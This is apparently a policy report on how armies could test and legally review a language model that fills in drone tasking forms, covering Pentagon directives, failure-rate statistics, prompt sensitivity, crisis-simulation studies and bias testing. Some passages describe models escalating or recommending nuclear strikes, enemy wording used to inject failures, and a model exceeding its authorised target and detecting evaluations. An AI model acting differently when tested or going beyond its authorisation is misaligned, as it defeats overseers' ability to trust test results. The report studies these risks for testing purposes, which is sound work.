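A language model can meet an explainability requirement if relevant personnel only need to explain how the technology works, what it is for and where it tends to go wrong. It fails if they must be able to explain why it wrote "vehicle" on a particular form, because its developers often cannot do that. The directive's text favours the less demanding reading. It requires an "appropriate" design, in proportion to the possible consequences, and its ethical principle of traceability requires only an "appropriate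 understanding" of the technology, its development and its operation. The manual is similarly undemanding, since it lists interpretability among the things to evaluate but sets no minimum.

However, even under the modest reading, a supplier should have to provide more than a general explanation of neural networks. If nobody can explain why an error occurs, the testers should at least be able to describe when it occurs, for example when orders are abbreviated or when villages share a name.

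### Rapid reprogramming

Tests of weapons that contain AI must confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the autonomy algorithms on new input data. For weapons that need senior review, engineers must also have demonstrated that they can correct unintended behaviour in time.

This clause seems to suit a language model best. Engineers can add a sentence to the model's standing instructions in a minute, for example "Never enter 'vehicle' when the order names a more specific target." Changing the weights takes longer, and the army may have neither the right nor the means to do it if the supplier controls them.

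A quick change may not be a correction, because the new sentence becomes part of the context for every order. It may stop the error with rocket launchers but cause another with supply trucks, for which "vehicle" was the right entry. In a convincing demonstration, engineers would take a real failure from the tests, correct it under time pressure, and show that it no longer occurs and that orders which worked before still do.

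### What the Pentagon's manuals and guidebooks add

The directive leaves the methods to other documents. According to CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, instructions and manuals set out what testers must do, and guidebooks explain how.

Manual 5000.101 should be the relevant document for operational tests, but its December 2024 version does not apply to generative AI, which includes language models. The Department of Defense wrote that it would update the manual once procedures for such systems mature. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as image recognition models usually do. It would therefore cover the drones' image recognition but not the language model that determines what they look for.

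The tasking component must still undergo operational testing despite the exclusion, because the directive requires it however the army buys the weapon. Testers must therefore test the component without an official procedure.

The manual requires test plans to account for hallucination, which it defines as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source, even though this failure is typical of the systems the manual excludes. It also recognises that AI can behave randomly, but its specific instruction on this concerns training, where repeated runs can produce "different models for the same set of training inputs". It has no procedure for a finished model that gives different answers to the same order, or for testing different wordings of a prompt.

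Several of the manual's methods would still work. The manual requires testers to keep an independent set of test cases that the developers never see, including unfamiliar and erroneous inputs. A supplier that hosts the model on its own servers could see every test order, so the army should run these tests on its own machines. The manual also mentions differential testing, which compares similar systems and treats disagreement as a sign of a fault. Testers could give the same orders to two language models and examine the forms that differ, although both models can make the same mistake.

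Other methods suit language models less well. Combinatorial testing systematically tries the possible combinations of input values. Ten target types, five kinds of search area and four kinds of time limit make only 200 combinations, but an operator can word each of them in countless ways. Another suggested measure compares the test data with the training data. The army needs the training data to calculate it, and a company that sells a general-purpose model may refuse to share them. The manual tells testers to seek such access through the contract, which is sensible if the company wants the contract enough to agree.

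The February 2025 guidebook covers developmental testing, which engineers do while building a system. It introduces government test teams to prompts with examples such as a request for a Shakespearean sonnet about cheeseburgers. It describes generative AI testing as "still in its infancy" and leaves emerging issues to later releases.

Its general advice on machine learning is more useful. Testers can use physics to predict where a shell or an aircraft will stop behaving smoothly, for instance near the speed of sound. The Department of Defense warns in the guidebook that machine-learning models can fail at scattered points in the middle of their normal range, and that no theory predicts where. Standard statistical designs, which estimate performance between the tested points, therefore tend to make such systems look more predictable than they are. The guidebook recommends measuring average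 and worst-case performance separately, and searching for the worst cases with a series of attacks, each based on the result of the one before.

The guidebook also notes that tests may be irreproducible in practice because testers cannot recreate exactly the same input. This is a serious problem for a camera, since the light is never quite the same twice. It is less of a problem for the tasking component, because testers can copy an order and its context letter for letter, though the resulting form may still differ.

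In September 2025 the Department of Defense (2025) issued a companion guidebook on developmental testing of autonomous systems, with a section on Directive 3000.09. Further secret guidance may have followed. The White House memorandum gave the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence until 3 October 2026 to submit standard test methods for AI. Other officials will review these methods, which will be published only "where appropriate".

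The memorandum's definitions suggest what those methods will have to measure. Robustness includes performing outside the intended operating conditions, so it goes beyond the normal use that a legal review considers. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, which seems to describe a language model with standing instructions better than it describes a missile. Reliability means performing "as required", so someone still has to specify the requirements.

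Congress may not fill this gap either. According to Liang, the Senate committee's draft would put the directive's test of functioning "as anticipated" into law and require human supervision, a way to stop the system and a fail-safe return to manual control. For the tasking component, manual control could mean filling in the form by hand, which is a good reason to keep operators in practice.

### Britain and Australia

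Other states' rules are broader than the American ones and less specific about tests. Britain's defence ministry issued JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. It covers AI throughout the ministry, not just in weapons, so it applies to the tool that only summarises drone reports, which probably falls outside the American directive.

JSP 936 implements five ethical principles that the ministry published in 2022. One requires AI systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. Another requires the relevant people to appropriately understand the systems and their outputs. The ministry accepted in 2022 that complete transparency about every system is neither desirable nor practicable. This position is close to the modest reading of "explainable", and Britain states it more openly. However, the reliability principle does not specify how many times a tester should repeat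 an order.

In a 2019 paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, Australia described a system of control in which testing is one of a series of stages that also includes legal review, training and rules of engagement. This suits a language model in one respect, since later stages can limit the harm from errors that testing did not remove, but only if the people in charge of those stages learn what the tests found. For example, a commander must know that the model confuses villages with similar names before writing a rule of engagement to deal with it.

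All three states have endorsed the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding American initiative under which military AI should have explicit, well-defined uses. The ethical principles in Directive 3000.09 contain the same requirement. Companies, however, train general-purpose language models for a broad range of uses, many of them not defined in advance.

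### Can the rules adapt to a general-purpose model?

The table compares the tasking component with the general headquarters assistant, which writes leave rosters and ranks buildings for attack. The comparison assumes that the directive applies to both.

| Requirement | Tasking component | Headquarters assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Function as anticipated | Can meet it, given lists of acceptable forms | Cannot show it, because nobody has listed all its uses |
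| Withstand an adaptive enemy | Only with controlled inputs and outside checks | Cannot show it if it reads documents the enemy may have written |
| Keep to limits, stop or ask | Only with limits the model cannot change | Only where other software enforces limits on its output |
| Analysis of emergent behaviour | Can meet it | Can meet it, but with large gaps |
| Auditable | Only with a full log | Only with a full log |
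| Transparent and explainable | Only on the modest reading, with the supplier's help | The same, but for many more uses |
| Rapid reprogramming | Can meet it for instructions, if retests show that the correction works | The same, but each change may affect every other use |

The case for adapting the existing rules is that they specify results rather than test methods. The directive would not have to change if testers found better ways to gain "sufficient confidence", and its drafters left room for judgement with words such as "appropriate". Steel has no specification as a gun barrel until somebody decides to make one from it. Similarly, people can write a specification for a system even if the model inside it has none, as the tasking component shows.

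However, the rules assume throughout that somebody has already specified what the system should do. The Department of Defense directive defines failure as a loss of "intended functionality" and requires tests that AI is robust "according to design requirements". Yet it assigns responsibility for concrete, testable requirements only for the non-AI parts of a weapon and for putting the ethical principles into practice. Reliability is one of those principles, so AI is partly covered, but the directive leaves a gap where a language model most needs a specification. AI agents that plan and carry out several steps on their own widen that gap, and Tan finds it unclear where they fit in the directive at all.

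The manual's exclusion of generative AI gives the sceptics some support, because it means the Pentagon's own operational testers did not consider their procedures ready for it in December 2024. The exclusion does not show that such procedures are impossible to write. The existing rules seem general enough for a narrow component, but they are not general enough for an assistant with no fixed list of uses.

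Even the tasking component can be only partly specified, however. A lawyer can state which forms are acceptable for a given order, but nobody can list the orders that operators will write. The army could require operators to use a fixed set of phrases, as artillery observers do when they call for fire. Testers could then cover the inputs properly, but a simple conventional program could also read such orders, so the army would no longer need a language model. As a compromise, operators could write freely while separate software compared each order with the kinds that testers have covered. The software would return any order that was too unfamiliar, and the operator would enter it by hand.

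## Testing with enough prompts and repetitions

Testers can try only a small sample of the orders that operators will write, and they must estimate the component's failure rate from that sample. Some orders are much more likely than others to go wrong, so the estimate depends on which ones the testers pick. If the temperature is above zero, the estimate also depends on chance, because the same order can produce different outputs. Trying more orders reduces both kinds of uncertainty, whereas repeating the same orders reduces only the uncertainty caused by this variation in outputs.

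### Estimating the rate when some runs fail

Suppose testers run 300 orders ten times each and count 30 failures in the 3,000 runs. The estimated failure rate is 1 per cent, but its standard error depends on how the failures are spread across the orders. If 30 different orders failed once each, the standard error is about 0.17 percentage points. If three orders failed all ten times, it is about 0.57 percentage points, because the estimate then depends on whether the sample happened to include those three orders.

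Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a calculation that handles both cases. Testers compute the share of failed runs for each order, average these shares, and derive the standard error from how much they differ between orders. The variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\mu_w}{R}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of orders, $R$ the number of runs per order, $\sigma_b^2$ the variation in failure probability between orders, and $\mu_w$ the average variation between runs of the same order. More repetitions shrink only the second term.

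Treating all 3,000 runs as separate tests is a common mistake. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 programming problems, with five runs of each under two prompts. Margins of error calculated from the pooled runs were about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems. The US standards institute NIST also distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of questions, and estimates the uncertainty of each differently. A weapons reviewer needs the figure for the wider population because operators will not limit themselves to the test orders.

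### How many clean runs a low rate requires

A component good enough to field should produce few failures in testing, and perhaps none. In the simplest case, every run uses a new order, drawn at random from normal use. If the true failure rate is $p$, one run goes well with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent runs all go well with probability $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below $p$, testers need so many runs that a component failing at rate $p$ would have at most a 5 per cent chance of a clean result:

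$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For small $p$ this is about $3/p$, which statisticians call the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to safety tests of language models and gets these numbers:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean independent runs needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
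| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

The limit calculated earlier for a campaign of 5,000 orders was one failure in 10,000, so testers would need about 30,000 runs without a failure. If a lawyer and an officer together spent 15 minutes preparing the scenario and acceptable forms for each test order, the work would take each of them about 7,500 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work.

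A test that allows no failures also rejects many good components. A component that fails an average of once in 10,000 orders is well within a limit of 1 in 1,000, but it has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 2,995 runs and being rejected. With about 6,300 runs, testers can allow two failures and still have 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, and the same component would pass about 97 per cent of the time.

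Testers must choose the test plan beforehand and report every attempt. A component that fails on average once in 1,000 orders has a 5 per cent chance of completing 2,995 runs with no failures. If the testers carry out the whole test ten times, with new orders each time, the chance that at least one test shows no failures rises to 40 per cent.

### Why ten repetitions are not ten tests

A team learns less from running 300 orders ten times each than from running 3,000 different orders once. If the system handles the order "Take out the launcher by the bridge" correctly once, it will probably do so the next nine times, and the team learns almost nothing about other orders from those nine runs. Counting all 3,000 runs as independent tests is a mistake that ecologists call pseudoreplication, and *GYROval* (2026) applies the term to tests of language models.

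Survey statisticians correct for it with the correlation $\rho$ between runs of the same order. It is 0 if such runs agree no more often than runs of different orders would, and 1 if they always agree. With $m$ runs per order, $n$ runs in total are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent runs. For 300 orders, ten runs each and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so the 3,000 runs count as about 545. A clean result then shows only that the failure rate is below about 0.55 per cent, or 1 in 180, instead of 1 in 1,000.

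Kaur warns that using this reduced number in the zero-failure formula gives only an approximation. She prefers a beta-binomial model, which assumes a particular spread of failure probabilities across orders. With the same correlation, that model gives a bound of about 0.34 per cent. The two methods give different bounds, but both are several times higher than the team's claim.

A test without failures cannot provide an estimate of the correlation, so the figure of 0.5 has to come from another source. If all 3,000 results are the same, there is no variation to attribute to differences between orders or between runs. A similar problem arose when Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked models whether various states should pursue nuclear weapons, and nearly every answer was no. DeepSeek's runs agreed on practically every prompt, but the statistic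 that measures agreement between runs was about zero, the value expected by chance.

Testers could use a correlation from tests that did produce failures. Zhou and colleagues measured values between 0.59 and 0.95. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports 0.50 to 0.93 when models judged the same item repeatedly. Ten of those judgments were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Compared with these values, 0.5 is optimistic, though rare failures on a targeting form may cluster differently.

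The reviewer can avoid guessing how strongly runs of the same order are correlated by counting orders instead of runs. Repeating an order can only make a hidden failure easier to find, so 300 independently drawn orders with no failures support an upper bound of about 1 per cent on the failure rate, whatever the correlation. For a component with temperature zero and deterministic serving, counting orders is the only correct method, because every run of an order gives the same result.

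### More orders or more repetitions?

The same 3,000 runs can therefore provide very different amounts of evidence. The table shows the highest failure rate that remains plausible, at 95 per cent confidence, after a test with no failures.

| Test plan | Worth in independent runs if $\rho = 0.5$ | Highest plausible rate if $\rho = 0.5$ | Highest plausible rate at any correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
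| 3,000 orders, once each | 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 1,000 orders, 3 times each | 1,500 | 0.20% | 0.30% |
| 300 orders, 10 times each | 545 | 0.55% | 1.0% |
| 100 orders, 30 times each | 194 | 1.5% | 3.0% |

The argument for repetition is that a run costs almost nothing once somebody has prepared the order. Zhou and colleagues derive the number of repetitions that gives the most precision for a fixed budget. If the correlation between runs of the same order is 0.5, this number is the square root of the cost of preparing an order divided by the cost of a run. It is ten when preparation costs 100 times as much as a run. Further repetitions add little. Even with unlimited repetitions, 300 orders would be worth only 600 independent runs, 55 more than with ten repetitions of each order.

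If the component samples at random, a few repetitions are also useful because a single run can differ from the usual result. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that one run of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, matched the majority verdict of 20 runs for only 92.5 per cent of prompts. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem to measure the correlation, then using the rest of the budget for new problems.

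Testers can also get more information from an expensive scenario by wording the order in ten different ways, since the list of acceptable forms stays the same. The results will still be correlated. Miller analysed a mathematics test that poses each question in several languages and found that the correct standard error was 1.88 times the naive one. With ten versions of each question, this implies a correlation of about 0.28. At that value, 300 scenarios in ten wordings would be equivalent to about 850 independent runs, compared with 545 for ten identical repetitions of each at a correlation of 0.5.

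Defence testers already have tools for such grouped data. *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* describes models that account for related observations, such as those from the same day of testing. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) applies the same family of models to AI. Testers could include one term for the scenario and another for the wording. If no failures occur, however, testers cannot estimate these terms from the results.

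The probabilities in the event log help here, because they show how close the component came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use such information to estimate how likely each query is to produce the unwanted behaviour. They find that the highest probabilities in a sample grow predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast behaviour for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. The behaviours they studied included help with dangerous chemistry but not errors on forms, so an army would have to validate the method on its own component before relying on it.

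### How much wording still matters

Early studies found that changes to a prompt's formatting or wording could have large effects. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only formatting, such as spacing and separators, and found that the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B differed by up to 76 percentage points. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45 points between the best and worst wordings for a larger model of the same generation. These models are long out of date, and nobody should use the figures to predict how a current one will behave.

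Later models do better, but their scores still depend on wording. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in standard tests without changing the right answers. They introduced typing errors, split or merged words, added irrelevant characters and had another model paraphrase the text. In a check of samples, 99.8 per cent kept all the crucial information. On six multiple-choice tests, the most damaging changes to individual words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. Paraphrasing lowered Claude's score by only 0.4 points but GPT-5's by 5.7. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have made it look worse than it would in normal use. Anthropic and OpenAI have both since released stronger models.

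For the tasking component, the result for typing errors is the more worrying one. Testers can ask a language model for 50 polished paraphrases of an order, but operators under fire will use abbreviations and misspell village names. Romanou and colleagues suspect that machine-written paraphrases may even make questions easier, because they standardise the language. Testers should therefore collect real orders from exercises, errors included, and use generated paraphrases only to supplement them.

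Some design choices reduce prompt sensitivity. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 50 open models in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* and found less sensitivity in larger models, in models fine-tuned on examples, and when the prompt contained worked examples. An army could add sample orders with correct forms to the standing instructions. But it should not assume that a more capable model is also more dependable. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured consistency, robustness and related properties in 15 models in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

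### Language models in simulated crises

Most public experiments on language models in military settings test how they give strategic advice. That use is closer to a headquarters assistant than to a component that fills in a form, but the experiments still show how such models respond when the subject is war.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which one model ran all eight nations as they interacted for 14 turns. Each nation chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, one of which began without any conflict. All five showed some escalation, often sudden and hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. One of the five had not received the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm,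 so the researchers reported its results separately.

A fixed list of actions may hide differences in what a model would recommend freely. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth therefore let five models write their own advice to a US president in a crisis over Taiwan (*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, 2024). They collected 20 responses to the same prompt in each of 20 simulations and scored how far the meanings differed. All five models gave substantially different advice from one response to the next. For example, GPT-4 proposed withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more troops for now in one response, and $200 million to speed up the delivery of automated defence systems in another.

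The researchers then set the temperature to zero and reworded the prompt without changing its meaning. For three of the four models compared, rewording caused about as much inconsistency as sampling at a temperature of 0.2, and for GPT-4 it caused less. These results are weaker than the claim in their abstract that rewording can cause more inconsistency than random sampling. Changing the crisis, the countries or the model's role had larger effects, but those changes could justify different advice. The study still shows that operators who word the same request differently can get inconsistent advice at temperature zero.

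More recent models remain inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios on nuclear policy and expanded them into 9,514 prompts by varying the country and adding sentences. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the scenarios on escalation, all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of prompts, and for 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs but not others. The researchers used a temperature of 1 and reordered the options each time, so the component's answers would probably vary less at its recommended settings.

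Consistent advice can still be unsafe. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation, but it also chose to use nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers. The advice also varied with the country being advised. Averaged across models, the share of nuclear threats and strikes was 31 per cent for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Some of this difference may reflect the countries' real policies, so it is not necessarily an error.

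Repeating one prompt many times does not show how a small addition to it could change a model's answers. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a nuclear power in the last round of a game against an opponent that could not retaliate. When victory was already certain, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 per cent of 30 runs in English and in none in Japanese. Adding one sentence that told the model to reason in English raised the English figure to 93 per cent, while an instruction to reason in Japanese instead gave 37 per cent. Five of the nine models recommended a launch in nearly every case, whatever the language. The prompt presented the task as a game to win, so these figures are not estimates of what the models would advise in a war.

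*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) found a similar effect from deadlines. Three models played 21 nuclear crisis games, 329 turns in all. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games against other models, but it won 75 per cent of those with a deadline, where it became much more aggressive. The number of games is small, but a test without deadlines would have given a misleading picture of this model.

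A narrower task should make a language model more consistent. Shrivastava and colleagues saw less variation when the models had to respond to a specific incident, and suspected that this left fewer reasonable options. The tasking component has even fewer, since an order usually has a right answer. The experiments are a reason to vary the context when testing this component, but they don't show how often it would fail.

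### When the test differs from the field

The zero-failure formula applies only if test orders resemble those given in the field. Kaur compared two popular collections of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real questions from chatbot users. The test prompts had a textual similarity score of about 0.18 against one another and 0.06 against the real questions. They do not represent ordinary use, though they may still resemble real attacks.

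More runs cannot make up for a kind of order that is missing from the sample. Suppose 10 per cent of field orders come from tired operators who abbreviate heavily, the component fails on one in 50 of these orders, and the testers included none of them. The overall failure rate is then at least 1 in 500, even if the component passed all 30,000 test runs. Testers should estimate how common each kind of order will be and sample in proportion. They must exclude the results of any search for worst cases from the estimated overall failure rate, because orders chosen for their difficulty are not representative of field orders.

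Hostile text is a different problem from random variation in wording. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) points out that sensitivity to wording has more serious consequences when somebody picks the wording to cause a failure. If giving a farm a certain name makes the model ignore protected sites, the enemy will use that name every time, so a low average failure rate offers no protection.

Testers who play the enemy usually learn from each attempt, so their attempts are not independent. Kaur argues that 100 attempts in one campaign count as a single trial. A campaign that finds nothing is still useful if the testers would very probably have found a weakness had there been one. To check this, the army can give them a version of the component with a known weakness. If the testers break unsafe versions 90 per cent of the time and acceptable ones 10 per cent of the time, one campaign that finds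 nothing divides the odds that the component is unsafe by nine.

Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently. In September 2026, OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reported a test of whether a model would go beyond its authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48 per cent of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings" and told readers to consider its findings on the model's awareness of evaluation. The November system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), reported that the newer model showed more signs of detecting evaluations.

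This kind of failure seems less likely in a model that only fills in a short form than in one that plans a long task. It can happen without anything like deception, because a model may respond differently to neat orders about invented villages than to messy orders about real ones. Testers can replay logged orders from exercises, remove labels such as "test", and check whether failures become more frequent as the inputs look more realistic. If the model does behave differently in tests, more runs of the same kind will repeat the misleading result.

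### What a clean result allows the reviewer to conclude

Suppose the tasking component has passed 3,000 different orders, drawn at random from a large collection of exercise orders, without a legally relevant failure. The reviewer may write, with 95 per cent confidence, that this configuration fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 orders of the kind sampled. If the exercises were realistic, this is strong evidence, much stronger than a demonstration with 20 well-chosen orders.

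The reviewer cannot claim that the component makes no such errors. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) makes the same point in general terms, that enough clean trials can show that a rate is below a chosen tolerance but not that it is zero. The overall figure also does not apply to each type of order. If 300 of the 3,000 orders were cancellations, the failure rate for cancellations could still be about 1 per cent.

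The 95 per cent means that a component that fails at the limit or more often would be caught by the test at least 95 per cent of the time. It is not the probability that this component meets the limit, which also depends on what the reviewer had reason to believe beforehand. If failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 had seemed equally likely, 3,000 runs without a failure would still leave an 18 per cent probability that the true rate was 1 in 1,000.

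Kaur would therefore set the amount of testing according to how bad a mistake would be. If fielding an unsafe component is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and both rates seemed equally likely at the start, the army needs about 9,200 clean runs to justify choosing the lower rate. That many runs is feasible for a form with a fixed set of fields, especially if software can generate some of the scenarios and their correct answers.

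The report to the reviewer has to give both the number of orders and the number of runs. Kaur describes an older Anthropic model card in which 4 of 328 prompts produced a harmful response. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers could not calculate the rate per response. A similar omission in a weapons review could lead the reviewer to mistake 300 orders for 3,000.

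Testing alone soon becomes impractical for limits much stricter than 1 in 10,000, because a limit ten times stricter requires ten times as many independent orders. The army then has to rely more on the separate software that checks forms for protected sites and boundaries, which testers can examine directly.

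## Testing for unequal errors across groups of people

A component can stay within its overall failure limit and still fail far too often for some people. Suppose that 5 per cent of orders concern villages where a minority lives, and that the component makes a legally relevant error on one in 100 of these orders but only one in 2,000 of the others. Its overall failure rate is then just under one in 1,000, although it is 20 times as likely to fail on an order concerning the minority's villages as on any other order. A test with 3,000 randomly drawn orders would produce about three failures, too few to reveal the pattern.

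### Whether the law requires a test by group

No rule expressly requires a weapons review to test for unequal errors across groups of people. In *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute in August 2025, the institute's Laura Bruun and Marta Bo found that no treaty provision or customary rule of the law of war mentions bias. They suggest that weapons reviews "could" test for discriminatory outputs across demographic variables, but they don't present this as existing law.

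The study draws on published literature, five interviews and a workshop where 15 experts discussed invented cases. It contains no measurements, so it can't show how often bias leads to an unlawful attack, but it describes two ways this might happen. A system may misidentify civilians as a threat, for example by treating prepaid phone cards as a sign of membership in an armed group when migrant workers also use them. Or it may fail to detect civilians, for example by estimating their number from phone activity where few people own phones.

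Misidentification bears on the rule of distinction, but experts disagree about how much the rule requires. Some experts cited in the SIPRI study think very general target profiles are hard to reconcile with the duty to assess each person or object in context. Others think the law gives armed forces broad discretion. The study takes a middle position, that an unreasonable criterion may violate the law if it leads to foreseeable and systematic errors. Failing to detect civilians affects the proportionality assessment, because a commander who does not know about them will underestimate the expected harm.

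The duty to take precautions is a stronger legal basis. It requires an army to take constant care to spare civilians and to do everything feasible to verify a target, and an army can breach it through negligence, without intending any harm. Changing the village names in existing test scenarios takes little effort, so an army would find it hard to argue that such a check was not feasible. Whether the army breached the duty depends largely on whether it could or should have foreseen the bias. Because this standard covers what the army should have foreseen as well as what it knew, deliberately avoiding tests is a poor defence.

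The prohibition of adverse distinction is the closest rule to a ban on biased weapons. It forbids treating people worse because of race, religion, sex or similar criteria. The rule clearly protects prisoners and others in an army's power. Some states and experts believe it also governs targeting, but this is unsettled. Where the rule applies, it probably also covers indirect discrimination, such as serving every prisoner the same meal regardless of religious dietary rules. A component that processes all place names in the same way, but often confuses those from one language, would be similar.

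Human rights law also prohibits discrimination, and Buchan stresses that an Article 36 review must consider human rights law where it binds the state. But how it applies during armed conflict is contested, and the United States has long maintained that the main treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, does not bind it outside its territory. Human rights law is therefore a weak basis for testing a component that assigns tasks to drones abroad, but it is more relevant to software that an occupying army uses at checkpoints.

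The wording of Article 36 may provide the best argument for checking for unequal errors. It requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit a weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". If the component is reliable in one region but constantly confuses villages in another, a reviewer cannot determine this from an average over both. The better view is therefore that a reviewer must check for unequal errors where there is a specific reason to expect them, such as an operation in a region whose language the supplier hardly tested. The law does not clearly require a full demographic audit of every weapon.

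### Political commitments on bias

States have made broader promises that are not legally binding. Under the 2023 Political Declaration on military AI, they should take "proactive steps to minimize unintended bias". *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) gives the text and its history. Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped develop the Declaration. By November 2023, 47 states had endorsed it, according to *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023).

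The word "minimize" reflects the view that nobody can eliminate unintended bias completely. The drafters wrote "unintended" because an army may want some kinds of bias. Steene and Jenks give the example of software that helps select people for promotion and deliberately favours those with language skills. But if an army deliberately tells a targeting system to treat men of a certain age as likely fighters, that bias is also intended, so the promise does not cover it, although the rule of distinction still does.

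The commitment applies to decision-support software as well as weapons, so it covers a tool that only summarises drone reports. But it isn't legally binding, and Article 36 doesn't make it part of a weapons review. Buchan points out that the article requires a legal assessment, not an ethical assessment based on principles of responsible AI.

The UN talks on autonomous weapons have produced similar language. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft from the group of government experts that conducted the talks, lists measures to prevent and mitigate unintended bias, including bias in data sets, among the steps that states "should" take "in addition to their legal obligations". In *Box IV* (2026), the Stop Killer Robots campaign wanted to delete that phrase and turn the whole text into a binding treaty.

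On 4 September 2026, the day the experts adopted their final report, Human Rights Watch (2026) was still urging them to keep the references to bias. According to a United Nations transcript from that day, Turkey was ready to join the consensus on the understanding that the agreed elements created no new legal obligations. *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a review conference in November ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The talks show that many states consider bias a problem but provide little support for a legal duty to test for it.

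### American policy and the "Equitable" principle

The Declaration's sentence on bias comes from the five ethical principles for AI that the US defence secretary adopted in February 2020. Under the "Equitable" principle, the Department of Defense promises to "take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias in AI capabilities". The department repeats the principles in Directive 3000.09 and requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with them from design to use.

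The principle does not specify which groups to compare, what to measure or how large a difference is acceptable. Under the directive, officials must develop concrete, testable requirements for implementing the principles, and these could include a test that compares errors across groups. Without such a requirement, a programme office could claim to have taken a deliberate step after only reading the supplier's description of its training data.

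Presidential policy has moved away from this kind of testing. President Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI in national security listed discrimination and bias among the risks that agencies had to monitor, assess and mitigate. President Trump's June 2026 order replaced it, and the new order's four aims do not include equity.

Recent American documents focus more on political slant. President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, tells agencies to buy language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, though it allows exceptions for national security systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy rejects models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with objectively truthful answers, and calls for benchmarks of model objectivity. A politically neutral model could still confuse two villages with Arabic names, but neither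 document calls for testers to compare a weapon's errors between groups of civilians.

If the 2023 directive is still in force, the "Equitable" principle binds the department's staff as internal policy. There appears to be no public order withdrawing it. But the department can remove the principle in the next version, and may already have done so in an unpublished update.

Officials who dislike the word "equitable" can still demand a group test on grounds of accuracy. Blanchard and Bruun (2024), in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish two meanings of "bias". The neutral meaning is any skew in performance, such as a self-driving car driving better in London because it was trained there. The other is unfair treatment of a group. States in the policy debate mostly worry about unfairness, but the neutral meaning is enough to justify the test. The directive requires a weapon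 to function as anticipated in realistic conditions, and an army that will operate in an Arabic-speaking country has not tested realistic conditions if all its test villages have English names.

### How a language model can make unequal errors

Much of the debate about bias in military AI concerns systems that use cameras, such as image recognition that works less well on people in wheelchairs. The drones in the tasking example also have cameras, which testers need to examine separately. The language model receives no pictures of people, so its errors depend on words associated with a group or a place, or on how the operator speaks and writes.

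| Source of the difference | Example | Possible legally relevant failure |
|---|---|---|
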